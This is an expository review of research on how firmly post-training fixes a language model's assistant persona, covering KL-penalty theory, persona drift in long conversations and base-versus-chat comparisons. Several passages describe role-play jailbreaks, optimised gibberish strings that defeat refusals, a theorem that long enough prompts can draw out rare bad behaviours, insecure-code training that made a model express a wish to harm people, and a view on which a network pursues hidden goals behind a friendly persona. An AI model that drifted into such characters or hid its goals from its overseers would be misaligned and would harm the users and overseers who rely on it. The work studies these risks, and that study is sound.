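# How strongly post-training fixes a language model's assistant persona

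## The assistant persona and what it would mean for training to fix it

An AI chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers train the model in two phases. Pre-training produces a base model by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token across a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into a chat model, which writes the assistant's turns in a conversation with a user.

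A chat model nearly always answers as a helpful AI assistant, while a base model can write in almost anyone's voice. How firmly post-training fixes the assistant persona is an open question. It matters in practice because anyone who uses a chat model for a long conversation or a long task relies on its character staying the same throughout.

### Why text prediction teaches many characters

A network predicts text better if it tracks what the writer knows, what they want and how they sound, because these affect what they write next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Continuing the story plausibly requires some model of what each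 character knows and wants.

Researchers use "persona" to mean a character that a model can write as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Under this definition, behaviour may vary with the situation, but values have to stay consistent. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona.

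Pre-training gives the assistant no special place among these characters. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prompted the base model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

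Yet a base model needs very little prompting to produce a rough assistant. Suppose the text has a line labelled "Human" that asks for a one-stanza poem, followed by an empty line labelled "Assistant". The most probable continuation is a poem, because an answer usually follows in documents laid out like that. At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used this method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, putting 14 fictional conversations, totalling 4,600 words, before the user's message. The assistant in those conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the examples showed it refusing a dangerous request, but the models still often avoided harmful behaviour, which suggests that they had extended a character from the examples to situations the examples didn't cover.

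That assistant exists only in the context: delete the 4,600 words and it is gone. Askell and colleagues also moved it into the weights, by a method they named context distillation. It trains a new model to minimise

D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ the one in training. D_KL measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, so the new model learns to predict without the prompt what the original predicted with it. The result behaved much like the prompted model on many of their tests, though human raters slightly preferred the prompted one (about 53% of the time). Current post-training goes far beyond this, but the experiment poses the problem neatly. A second prompt can displace a character that a first prompt created. It is much less obvious what a second prompt can do once the character is in the weights.

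### What post-training rewards

Developers combine several kinds of post-training:

- Supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing, token by token, the assistant's answers in example conversations.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards whole answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers.
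- Character training rewards answers that match a written description of the assistant's traits and values.
- Reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL, also RLVR) rewards answers that an automatic check accepts, mostly in mathematics and code.

Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course that supervised fine-tuning usually counts only the assistant's tokens towards the loss, so the model learns how to respond but gets no direct training in how users write. RLHF usually assumes that the probability of people preferring answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then raises the expected score minus a penalty, β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), for moving the model π away from a reference model π_ref.

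Developers have published little about how they do character training. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 in 2024 and aimed mostly at broad traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness, rather than particular opinions. Lambert, in *Lecture 13*, quotes Amanda Askell's account of the procedure, in which the model generates questions relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they show the trait. Anthropic now describes Claude's character in a long prose document it calls a constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

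Reasoning RL, at least in its plain form, does not reward any particular character. A checker that compares the final number with the right one would give a correct solution the same reward whatever voice it was written in.

The line between pre-training and post-training is also blurred. Minder and colleagues inserted first-person reflections by the intended assistant into about 10% of their pre-training documents, starting with the first tokens, then used post-training to attach that persona to the assistant's turns. Most developers don't do this, but ordinary web text now contains so much writing about earlier chatbots that a recent base model has probably learned something about the assistant persona before post-training starts.

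### The chat template

A chat template is a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. The three usual roles are user, assistant and system, which carries background instructions. Software renders the whole conversation, including the model's earlier answers, as a single string and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the text.

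Post-training uses these markers throughout, so they are a strong cue for the assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the template, it produced the end of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code. The cue can fail even with the template. When the user's message was only the placeholder "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 carried on with a Python script, apparently because the string looked like part of a program. These cases are unusual, and the dispute is about how much the rest of the context can change who answers in ordinary conversations that use the template.

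### Near-fixed identity or sharpened prior

A prior over personas is the probability that a model in effect assigns to each persona before taking the content of the context into account. The prior summarises what the network writes, since nobody has found a table of personas inside one. A base model spreads this probability widely. Post-training shifts much of it to the assistant, and the assistant's share is the prior's concentration.

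On the sharpened-prior view, post-training mostly makes the assistant very probable at the start, and the context still counts as evidence about who is writing. This view fits the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects and refines a character learned in pre-training. On the near-fixed view, context changes the topic, the task and perhaps the tone, but hardly ever changes which character answers.

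Suppose a man asks an assistant for help with a cover letter, and it edits the letter. Over the next forty turns, he describes his divorce, starts calling the assistant Dana, and reminisces about a lake house where he and Dana spent their summers as students. He never asks the assistant to pretend to be Dana, but he then asks whether it still misses the house.

If training has nearly fixed the assistant's identity, the user gets essentially the same reply at turn forty as at turn two. The model says that it is an AI, has no summers to miss, and would be glad to hear about the house. If training has only sharpened a prior, he still gets that reply at turn two, because one strange question is weak evidence against a strong prior. By turn forty, the context holds dozens of messages like those people send to old friends, and perhaps several replies in which the model didn't correct him for calling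 it Dana, so the chance of an answer in Dana's voice should have risen. That chance should rise further with more such turns, fall if he remarks that he is talking to software, and return to its old level in a new chat, because the weights haven't changed.

Both views agree about the first few turns, so short tests can't distinguish them. If the model hasn't departed from the assistant persona by turn forty, the sharpened prior could still be right, because a sufficiently concentrated prior would take more than forty turns of evidence to overcome. A single reply from Dana rules out only the strictest version of a fixed identity. A more informative test would measure how the probability of a departure changes as context of a given kind accumulates.

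Models can depart from the assistant persona. Lambert reproduces an example from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which looks inside the network for a direction that separates the default assistant from other roles. At turn 16 of a therapy-like conversation, the model wrote "I want it to be just us, forever". One selected transcript is enough to show that this can happen, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

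### Identity, register and values

An answer from Dana would change several things at once, and they need not move together.

A model's description of itself is the easiest part of the persona to check, but models that otherwise behave as assistants often describe themselves wrongly. In Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short public summary of the theory, Claude tells employees that it will deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors". Marks and colleagues attribute such statements to the human characters that the assistant draws on. A false claim to be human is therefore fairly weak evidence that a different character has replaced the assistant.

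Register is the manner of an answer, such as whether it is hedged or committed, impersonal or personal. It can change a lot without other parts of the persona changing. Lambert shows how several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained to have a different character, respond to a question about where to buy steroids. The sarcastic one jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone, but all of them decline to help. A study that scores only warmth or formality would find large differences between these models and miss that they all refuse.

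Researchers can measure a model's values through its choices, without asking it about itself. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless task and a harmful one, and cut the message off just before the result. In one example, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants, its base model treated the coin as roughly fair.

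In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on open models with 400 items. The score was the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one. Base models scored near zero, while six chat models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored from +0.08 (Llama 3.1 8B) to +0.66 (Qwen 2.5 14B). Larger models in a family tended to score higher, though one small Gemma model scored slightly below zero, which Nguyen doesn't explain. The result of the coin flip appears in the user's turn, so the preference affects more than the assistant's own turns. The experiment doesn't show whether this is the assistant character influencing text outside its turns or a change to the predictor as a whole.

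Two more results from Nguyen suggest that the three senses should be kept separate. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a model whose developers released every training checkpoint, the score stayed flat during supervised fine-tuning. It jumped at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, a relative of RLHF that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. So the stage that teaches a model to answer like an assistant may not be the one that gives it an assistant's preferences, though this is one model and a synthetic test. Nguyen also applied small add-on weight changes that other researchers had trained on reckless sports or financial advice. These turned Llama 3.1 8B's score negative, to −0.14 and −0.17, a change that asking the model its name would probably not have revealed.

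### Drift and requested role-play

Persona drift is a change in the persona a model expresses within one context while its weights stay the same, so the term excludes the add-on weights described above. Drift also differs from role-play on request. In Lambert's example of a chat template, the system message tells a friendly chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate. When the model does so, it is still the assistant, following a persona prompt, which is an instruction that assigns it a role. Marks and colleagues make a similar distinction about training, noting that praising a child for bullying teaches him to be a bully, whereas praising him for playing a bully in the school play teaches him to act.

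The practical test is how an assistant playing a character responds to something outside the game. It should break character if the user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person, refuse anything it would normally refuse, and return to normal when the user says the game is over. The model playing Dana fails the first requirement, and nobody had asked it to play her.

In practice, the boundary between performing a role and drifting from the assistant persona is blurry. Some jailbreaks, prompts meant to get forbidden answers out of a model, wrap a harmful request in a role-play so that the model will adopt the character's values as well as its voice. If the model complies, the assistant's values have given way even though the user explicitly asked for the role-play. A role-play of two hundred turns may also begin as a performance and end as drift, with no single turn where it changed.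 In such cases, we can tell whether the assistant persona is still present only by looking at the choices the model makes.

A chat model can also lose its assistant persona without drifting into another character. When researchers asked one to repeat a single word many times, its output eventually decayed into text resembling pre-training data. Marks and colleagues interpret this as the persona breaking down.

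### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how firmly training fixes the assistant comes from:

- theoretical arguments about what post-training does to the prior;
- comparisons of what base and chat models write;
- measurements of activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it processes text;
- experiments that fill the context with examples of another character and count how many it takes;
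- long simulated conversations;
- reports from deployed assistants, where the users are real and the conditions uncontrolled;
- comparisons across RLHF steps, across model sizes, and between models with and without reasoning RL;
- training experiments that try to strengthen the persona or put another in its place.

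## Theoretical arguments for a movable prior and for a fixed identity

RLHF penalizes a model for moving away from the reference model, and the exact optimum under this penalty is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. In theory, RLHF therefore makes some characters far more likely than others but doesn't remove any of them. The case for a sharpened prior starts from this result, while people who argue for a fixed identity start from the ways a real chat model might depart from it.

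### What the KL penalty preserves

For a context x and an answer y, write r(x, y) for the reward, π₀ for the reference model and π for the model in training. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average E runs over answers that π writes, and β sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the maximum, which for a single context is

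π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the maximum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log π*(y | x) − β log π₀(y | x) + β log Z(x)

Putting this into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues prove this for whole sequences of text, with β set to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a short proof that keeps β throughout.

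The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. Without the penalty, the best solution would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly. In practice, this concentration produces repetitive and less fluent text.

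Suppose the reference model gives odds of 1 to 99 that an answer will come in the assistant's voice rather than another character's. Suppose also that the assistant's answer scores 1 point higher and that β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000, which turns 1 to 99 into about 222 to 1. Roughly one answer in 220 would still come in the other voice.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. Halving β gives odds of almost 5 million to 1, while halving the reward gap gives only 1.5 to 1. Developers also usually start RLHF after supervised fine-tuning, so the assistant would begin with much better odds than 1 to 99. We can therefore conclude from the formula that the prior stays finite, but we can learn very little from it about how sharp the prior is.

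A hard rule would instead exclude some text completely. Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution for a chatbot that must never curse. Any text with a curse word has zero probability, and all other text keeps its relative probability. A developer could define a target that excludes a persona in the same way, although training would only approximate it.

### From answers to personas

RLHF scores answers, and personas gain or lose only through the answers they would give. Suppose π₀ is a mixture in which persona k has weight w_k. The optimum gives that persona a new weight proportional to

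w_k · E_k[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

where E_k averages over the answers persona k would write. If an accountant with a dry sense of humour answers tax questions as well as the assistant does, tax questions barely reduce the accountant's share. To separate the two, training needs situations in which they would answer differently and the reward model prefers the assistant. The same formula also changes the answers within each persona, since its better-scoring answers gain probability too. So the optimum both selects a character and alters it.

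Real training runs only approximate this theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same Bayesian result but notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a chosen distance. In RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account doesn't yet explain why.

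### Context as evidence

Messages in a conversation can count for or against the assistant in the same way that rewards do. Let L₀ be the logarithm of the odds that the assistant is answering at the start of a chat. After n turns, Bayes' rule gives

L_n = L₀ − (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n)

where e_t = log [P(turn t | other persona) / P(turn t | assistant)], with both probabilities taking the earlier turns into account. The unit is the nat, which is the unit of natural logarithms. A turn with e_t = 0.5 is about 1.65 times as likely in a conversation with the other persona as in one with the assistant. When L_n reaches zero, the odds are even.

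The KL optimum gives this formula if the reward gap stays the same as the conversation grows. In any context, the trained model's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds in that context plus the reward gap divided by β, so training adds a constant bonus for the assistant to log-odds that change with every message.

In the example of the man who calls his assistant Dana, suppose each turn carries 0.5 nats of evidence for Dana. If the assistant starts with a probability of 0.999, L₀ is 6.9 and the odds are even after about 14 turns. Raising the starting probability to 0.999999 multiplies the starting odds by about a thousand, but L₀ only doubles to 13.8, and the odds are even after about 28 turns. Doubling the number of turns again, to 56, would take starting odds of more than a trillion to one.

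The change is also fairly sudden. At 0.5 nats a turn, Dana's probability is too small to notice for a long stretch, then rises from 10% to 90% in about nine turns.

The model's own replies are also part of the context. Dana would be very unlikely to write "I'm an AI, so I have no summers to miss", so that reply shifts the odds back towards the assistant. A warm reply that doesn't correct the name shifts them towards Dana. If the model samples its replies from the mixture, many small shifts towards the assistant balance a few large shifts towards Dana. The replies then leave Dana's probability unchanged on average, so any steady shift has to come from the user.

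### A theorem about behaviours that remain possible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result with the same logarithm in it. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component and P₊ a well-behaved one. A scoring function rates the behaviour in each sentence from −1 to +1. The theorem needs three assumptions:

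- α is greater than zero, so training has made the bad component rare without removing it.
- The bad component's expected score is at or below some negative number γ in every context.
- The two components stay distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence from P₋ carries on average more than d nats of evidence for P₋ over P₊, however long the text already is. (Wolf and colleagues call this quantity β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

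Then, for any small ε, some prompt exists that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than

(1/d) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Making the behaviour rarer lengthens the required prompt only through log(1/α), just as a sharper prior added only a few more turns with Dana. The argument doesn't depend on the behaviour being harmful, so it would apply equally to a harmless persona with a recognisable way of behaving.

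Wolf and colleagues find that in a conversation, the user has to supply more text the more the model writes, because the model's early replies probably come from the well-behaved component. A fixed instruction at the start of the context also raises the bound, by at least one sentence for each sentence of the instruction.

Their measurements suggest that each sentence can carry far more than 0.5 nats of evidence. For Llama 2 13B Chat and a behaviour they label agreeableness, they estimate d at about 20 nats a sentence, and P₋ outweighs the assistant after about three sentences. At that rate, making α a thousand times smaller would delay the change by only about a third of a sentence. They couldn't extract the real P₋ from the network, so they trained a copy of the model to show the opposite behaviour and used that instead. That copy may be much easier to tell apart from the assistant than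 a character that emerges in ordinary conversation.

The same experiment on the base model gave a d about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that RLHF makes unwanted behaviour rarer but also more distinctive. If they are right, a model could start with a sharper prior and still need less contrary text to lose its persona, because each sentence would shift it further.

The theorem guarantees that some prompt exists, but it does not show that ordinary users will write one, and it covers only the next sentence. It also depends on modelling the distribution as two parts that stay distinguishable in a particular way. Any distribution can be split in two, but there may be no split that meets this condition. Wolf and colleagues can relax the condition to let the evidence that distinguishes the parts fade slowly, but then the simple logarithmic bound no longer holds. If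 the evidence fades fast enough, there may be no amount of text that is sufficient.

### How an identity could still be nearly fixed

One way to get a nearly fixed identity is for post-training to make the model insensitive to contrary evidence. We can write this with a discount λ between 0 and 1:

L_n = L₀ − λ · (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n)

Exact Bayesian updating has λ = 1. With λ = 0, the assistant's odds wouldn't change even if messages to Dana filled the context.

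Training could plausibly lower λ. Supervised fine-tuning usually computes no loss on the user's tokens, so it puts no particular pressure on the model to keep accurate beliefs about which users write to which characters. The model could fit most of its training examples with the crude rule that whatever follows the assistant marker comes from the assistant. Developers can also include conversations in which users try to talk the model out of its persona, and reward it for keeping that persona.

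The KL optimum allows the model to resist evidence against its trained identity, but only up to a limit. If the reward model's scores span a range R, training can't multiply the odds between two answers by more than exp(R/β). With R = 10 and β = 0.1, the log odds can shift by at most 100 nats, enough to offset 200 turns that each supply 0.5 nats of contrary evidence. Such an identity could be moved in principle, but it would stay fixed for nearly all users. For the model to ignore evidence without limit, training would have to depart from the optimum, for instance by settling on the crude rule.

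The other way is for the evidence itself to be weak. An AI assistant could plausibly appear in any conversation, since people ask chatbots about tax, tell them about their divorces and give them pet names. A message that begins "Dana, do you remember the lake house?" is a little surprising in a chat with an assistant, but it would be much more surprising in a court transcript. If the model has learned that users send assistants all sorts of messages, P(turn t | assistant) is never very low, and e_t stays close to zero even with λ = 1.

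Each new message may also add less evidence than the last. After thirty messages to an old friend, for example, the thirty-first gives the model almost no new evidence. If the first odd message carries 0.5 nats and each later one carries half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 1 nat. Starting odds of 999 to 1 would fall toward about 370 to 1 but no further. This violates the theorem's assumption that the components stay distinguishable.

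Weaker evidence protects the persona much better than a sharper prior does. The table gives the probability that another persona is answering.

| Turns | Prior 0.999, 0.5 nats a turn | Prior 0.999999, 0.5 nats a turn | Prior 0.999, 0.05 nats a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 96% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The last column fits equally well a model that ignores nine-tenths of strong evidence and one that gives full weight to weak evidence. User messages alone can't separate the two. A researcher might separate them by filling the assistant's own turns with replies in a voice the assistant would never use. Those replies would be strong evidence against even a very adaptable assistant, so a model that updates properly should shift away from the assistant persona, while an insensitive one should not.

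### Simulators, role-play and the void

Four accounts of chat models make different assumptions about the quantities in this formula. None of them is mathematical, so the predictions about concentration below are inferences from their general positions.

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, treats the language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulated. On this view, the assistant is one simulated character among many. Post-training can raise L₀ a great deal, but context should still count as evidence, because a simulator uses context to infer who is writing.

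Shanahan and colleagues (2023) describe a chatbot's behaviour as role-play, but their account doesn't require an actor with a settled identity underneath the role. The conversation so far limits which characters could be speaking, and usually leaves more than one possibility. We'd expect the distribution over characters to be highly concentrated in conversations that look like ordinary assistance, and less so in other conversations.

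In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the assistant is an under-specified character, and that developers asked models to play someone about whom there was very little to know. This suggests that the label "AI assistant" could be firmly fixed while almost everything else about the character remained easy to change. Suppose the assistant has a prior of 0.999, split equally between ten versions that differ in warmth, candour and ambition. The odds between any two versions are even, so a single turn with 0.5 nats of evidence for one over the other shifts the odds to 1.65 to 1 in its favour. The context would then change which version the model plays, even though the model would still call itself an assistant.

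Jan Kulveit's three-layer model comes closest of the four to describing a fixed identity. It places a stable character layer between the language model's surface reactions and the text predictor underneath. On this model, tone should shift easily with context, while the character's values and sense of what it is should stay stable. Prolonged pressure might still get past the character layer, since the predictor remains beneath it, but a change of tone would be weak evidence that this had happened.

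### The persona selection model as a theory

Marks and colleagues cite janus, Shanahan and nostalgebraist among their forerunners and do not claim that the basic idea is original. Their version is more explicit about training. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the assistant in a dialogue might be like. Each training example then acts as evidence, increasing the weight of hypotheses that predicted the rewarded answer and reducing the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so both chance and the context affect which version of the assistant appears.

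This is a sharpened-prior theory, but much of the movement it allows is between versions of the assistant. For example, Marks and colleagues argue that when a prompt is filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, it gives the model overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything. The character is still an AI assistant, but its values have changed.

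The strongest evidence for the theory comes from models trained on unusual data. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into a client's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made malicious personas more likely. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the model doesn't become malicious in unrelated conversations.

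The theory might have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so it would also have seemed natural for the model to stay friendly. In these data, though, the assistant adds a vulnerability nobody asked for, which does look worse than carelessness. The theory has to predict that the model becomes more malicious than it was at the start, and it does. Still, predictions made before an experiment would be better evidence for the theory than this after-the-fact explanation.

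Marks and colleagues also give a reason to expect training to reuse personas. A network that can already write as thousands of goal-directed characters can fit the post-training data by adjusting one of them, which is simpler than building a new kind of agent. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs. The argument is more about where the assistant persona comes from than how firmly training fixes it, since a heavily adapted character could end up with very little competition from other personas.

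### Operating system, router and shoggoth

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the assistant persona explains, and they set out a range of views.

On the operating-system view, the network is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and any goals in the output belong to the simulated characters. In the strict form of this view, a chat model is still a pure predictor. In a looser form, it may also have small additions such as a content filter. The log-odds formula fits the strict form best, since a pure predictor should weigh context as evidence about who is speaking.

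On the router view, post-training also builds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray Alice as lying, or it could switch to Bob, whose denial would be honest, whenever the Olympics come up. Such a router could keep one persona in place for hundreds of turns and then switch at a single word. No single prior would describe that model, and gradually building up context would be the wrong way to test it.

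The shoggoth view is named after an alien monster that internet memes show wearing a friendly mask. It holds that the network has its own goals and plays the assistant only because that serves them. If so, the assistant might stay fully consistent under every kind of conversational pressure, yet disappear once a change in the situation made the act pointless. The persona's stability in tests would then be weak evidence about the prior over personas. Marks and colleagues think this conflicts with experience of chat models so far, but they remain unsure which view is right.

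### Where conditioning is too strong

The simplest version of the sharpened prior is the claim that fine-tuning is conditioning, meaning that a chat model is just the base model's predictions updated on the training examples. Marks and colleagues find this "somewhat too strong" for the evidence, partly because of behaviour that an update about who the assistant is wouldn't obviously change, such as the coin-flip result and the refusal to continue some dangerous texts even without a chat template.

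They also point to internal features that chat models have and their base models lack. In one study, these made up under 1% of the features and often concerned refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. An assistant would need to resist pressure in similar situations, so even this small share could matter a lot for the persona. Marks and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether such features extend the assistant character or represent something learned from scratch.

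Evidence about skills is similarly mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, as we'd expect if post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. But Donoway and colleagues found that small pre-trained models seemed to gain the ability to solve hard chess puzzles during fine-tuning. If training can build a new skill, it could perhaps also build a mechanism that keeps the assistant in place, which would mean a λ well below 1. More reinforcement learning would give training more room to build such a mechanism.

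Some departures from the persona may not be responses to evidence. Researchers have used optimisation to find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues think such a string disrupts the simulation, much as getting an author drunk would change how they wrote a character. They doubt that the model treats the string as a sign of a more compliant character. Such failures could happen even to a model with an extremely sharp prior, so they are poor evidence of how sharp the prior is.

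## Comparisons of what base and chat models write

The most direct way to see what post-training changes is to give a base model and its chat version the same text and compare what they write. The chat model's answers usually vary much less. This could be because the prior over personas has become sharper, or because a single persona has settled on fixed phrasing. Most of these comparisons measure only wording, so they can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

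### Early comparisons, 2022 to 2024

The best-known early account is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which janus wrote for Conjecture, an AI safety company. It compared davinci, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 base models, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied in almost the same words every time that there is no one answer and that it is up to the individual to decide. The model often gave its next token a probability above 99%.

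janus then edited the answer partway through and let the model continue. After most edits, the text accommodated the new words for a while and then returned to the same conclusion. One edit did break the pattern, and the model wrote that bugs are probably real. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before sampling, didn't bring the variety back. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

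When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 gave 97 disproportionately often, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly. But when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution than davinci did. The same code evened out the answers much less inside a chat. So the model could still produce varied numbers, but the question-and-answer format partly prevented this.

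The post originally blamed RLHF, but this was wrong. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a supervised method called FeedME and used RLHF only for its successor, text-davinci-003. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the supervised model had collapsed more than the RLHF one, and that some RLHF models were less predictable than their base models. A commenter on that post was unconvinced, because text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT kept writing rhyming poems even when told not to. Both observations could be correct, because a model's word choices may vary even if it writes only rhyming poems, and a measure of token probabilities would not detect that pattern.

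*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Kirk and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ordering, with RLHF models producing less diverse output than supervised ones. So by 2024 there was good evidence that post-training narrows output, but no good evidence about which part of post-training was responsible.

Opinion surveys can compare models' views as well as their wording. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar and colleagues, put survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the developers had adapted the other five using human feedback. The score measured how closely a model's distribution of answers matched that of people in the US. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, a model that always picks the majority answer scores worse than one that also splits 60 to 40. This is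 relevant to personas because a model that writes as many characters should answer more like a population, while a model with one character should answer more like a single respondent. But prompt formatting can also change the answers, so a small difference between two models may not reflect a difference in opinions.

Lin and colleagues compared models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). Llama 2's chat model wrote an answer, and at each position they checked how highly the base model ranked the token the chat model had chosen. They concluded that post-training shifts relatively few tokens. However, the base model was reading the answer the chat model had written so far, and a good predictor will continue polite advice after two paragraphs of it. The method therefore shows that a base model can continue an assistant's answer, but it provides much less evidence about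 how often the base model would start writing as an assistant on its own.

### Entropy, branching factor and KL divergence

Later studies mostly use three related measures. The entropy of a model's next token is

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where the sum runs over every token y. It is zero when one token is certain, and log n when n tokens are equally likely. Adding up the expected entropy at each step gives the entropy of a whole answer, H(Y | x), where x is the prompt.

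Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, turn this into a branching factor for answers of N tokens:

B = exp(H(Y | x) / N)

The branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens. A model that chose evenly between three tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 3. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so Yang and colleagues estimate it by sampling 50 answers to each prompt.

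Entropy and branching factor describe one model at a time, whereas per-token KL divergence compares two. At each position in an answer from the chat model, it is

D = Σ p_chat(y) · log [p_chat(y) / p_base(y)]

with both models reading the same preceding text. Suppose a chat model begins "Certainly" with probability 0.9 and "Dude" with probability 0.1, while its base model has these the other way round. Their entropies are identical, but the KL divergence is about 1.8 nats. Summed over an answer, this is the quantity that the RLHF penalty limits when the reference model is the base model.

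None of these measures refers to personas. If K stands for the persona that is writing, we can split the entropy of the answers to a given prompt into two parts:

H(Y) = I(Y; K) + H(Y | K)

I(Y; K) is how much an answer reveals about which persona wrote it, and H(Y | K) is the average variety of answers within a persona. A model can have more personas than another and still produce less varied output. For example, a model with one persona that has a hundred equally likely replies has an entropy of log 100, or 4.6 nats, while a model with ten equally likely personas that each have a single, different reply has an entropy of only 2.3 nats.

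### How much post-training narrows the output

Yang and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news writing, stories and a few other tasks. They measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, but the drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or prompt complexity did.

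We'd also expect a base model to be choosing a character at the start of an answer, so the fall from 12 to 1.2 could partly reflect a sharper prior over personas. But the chat models received their prompts in the official chat template, which establishes what kind of document they are in before they write anything. A base model given an unformatted prompt has to infer this. Some of the difference therefore comes from the format, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the new weights.

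The sampling also hides rare personas. Yang and colleagues sampled each token from only the most probable options, which together made up 90% of the probability. If "Certainly" has a probability of 0.92, no other opening can be sampled, including those that would have introduced another character. The gap between base and chat models also depends on the task and the settings. On science and mathematics questions at a lower temperature, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the chat version.

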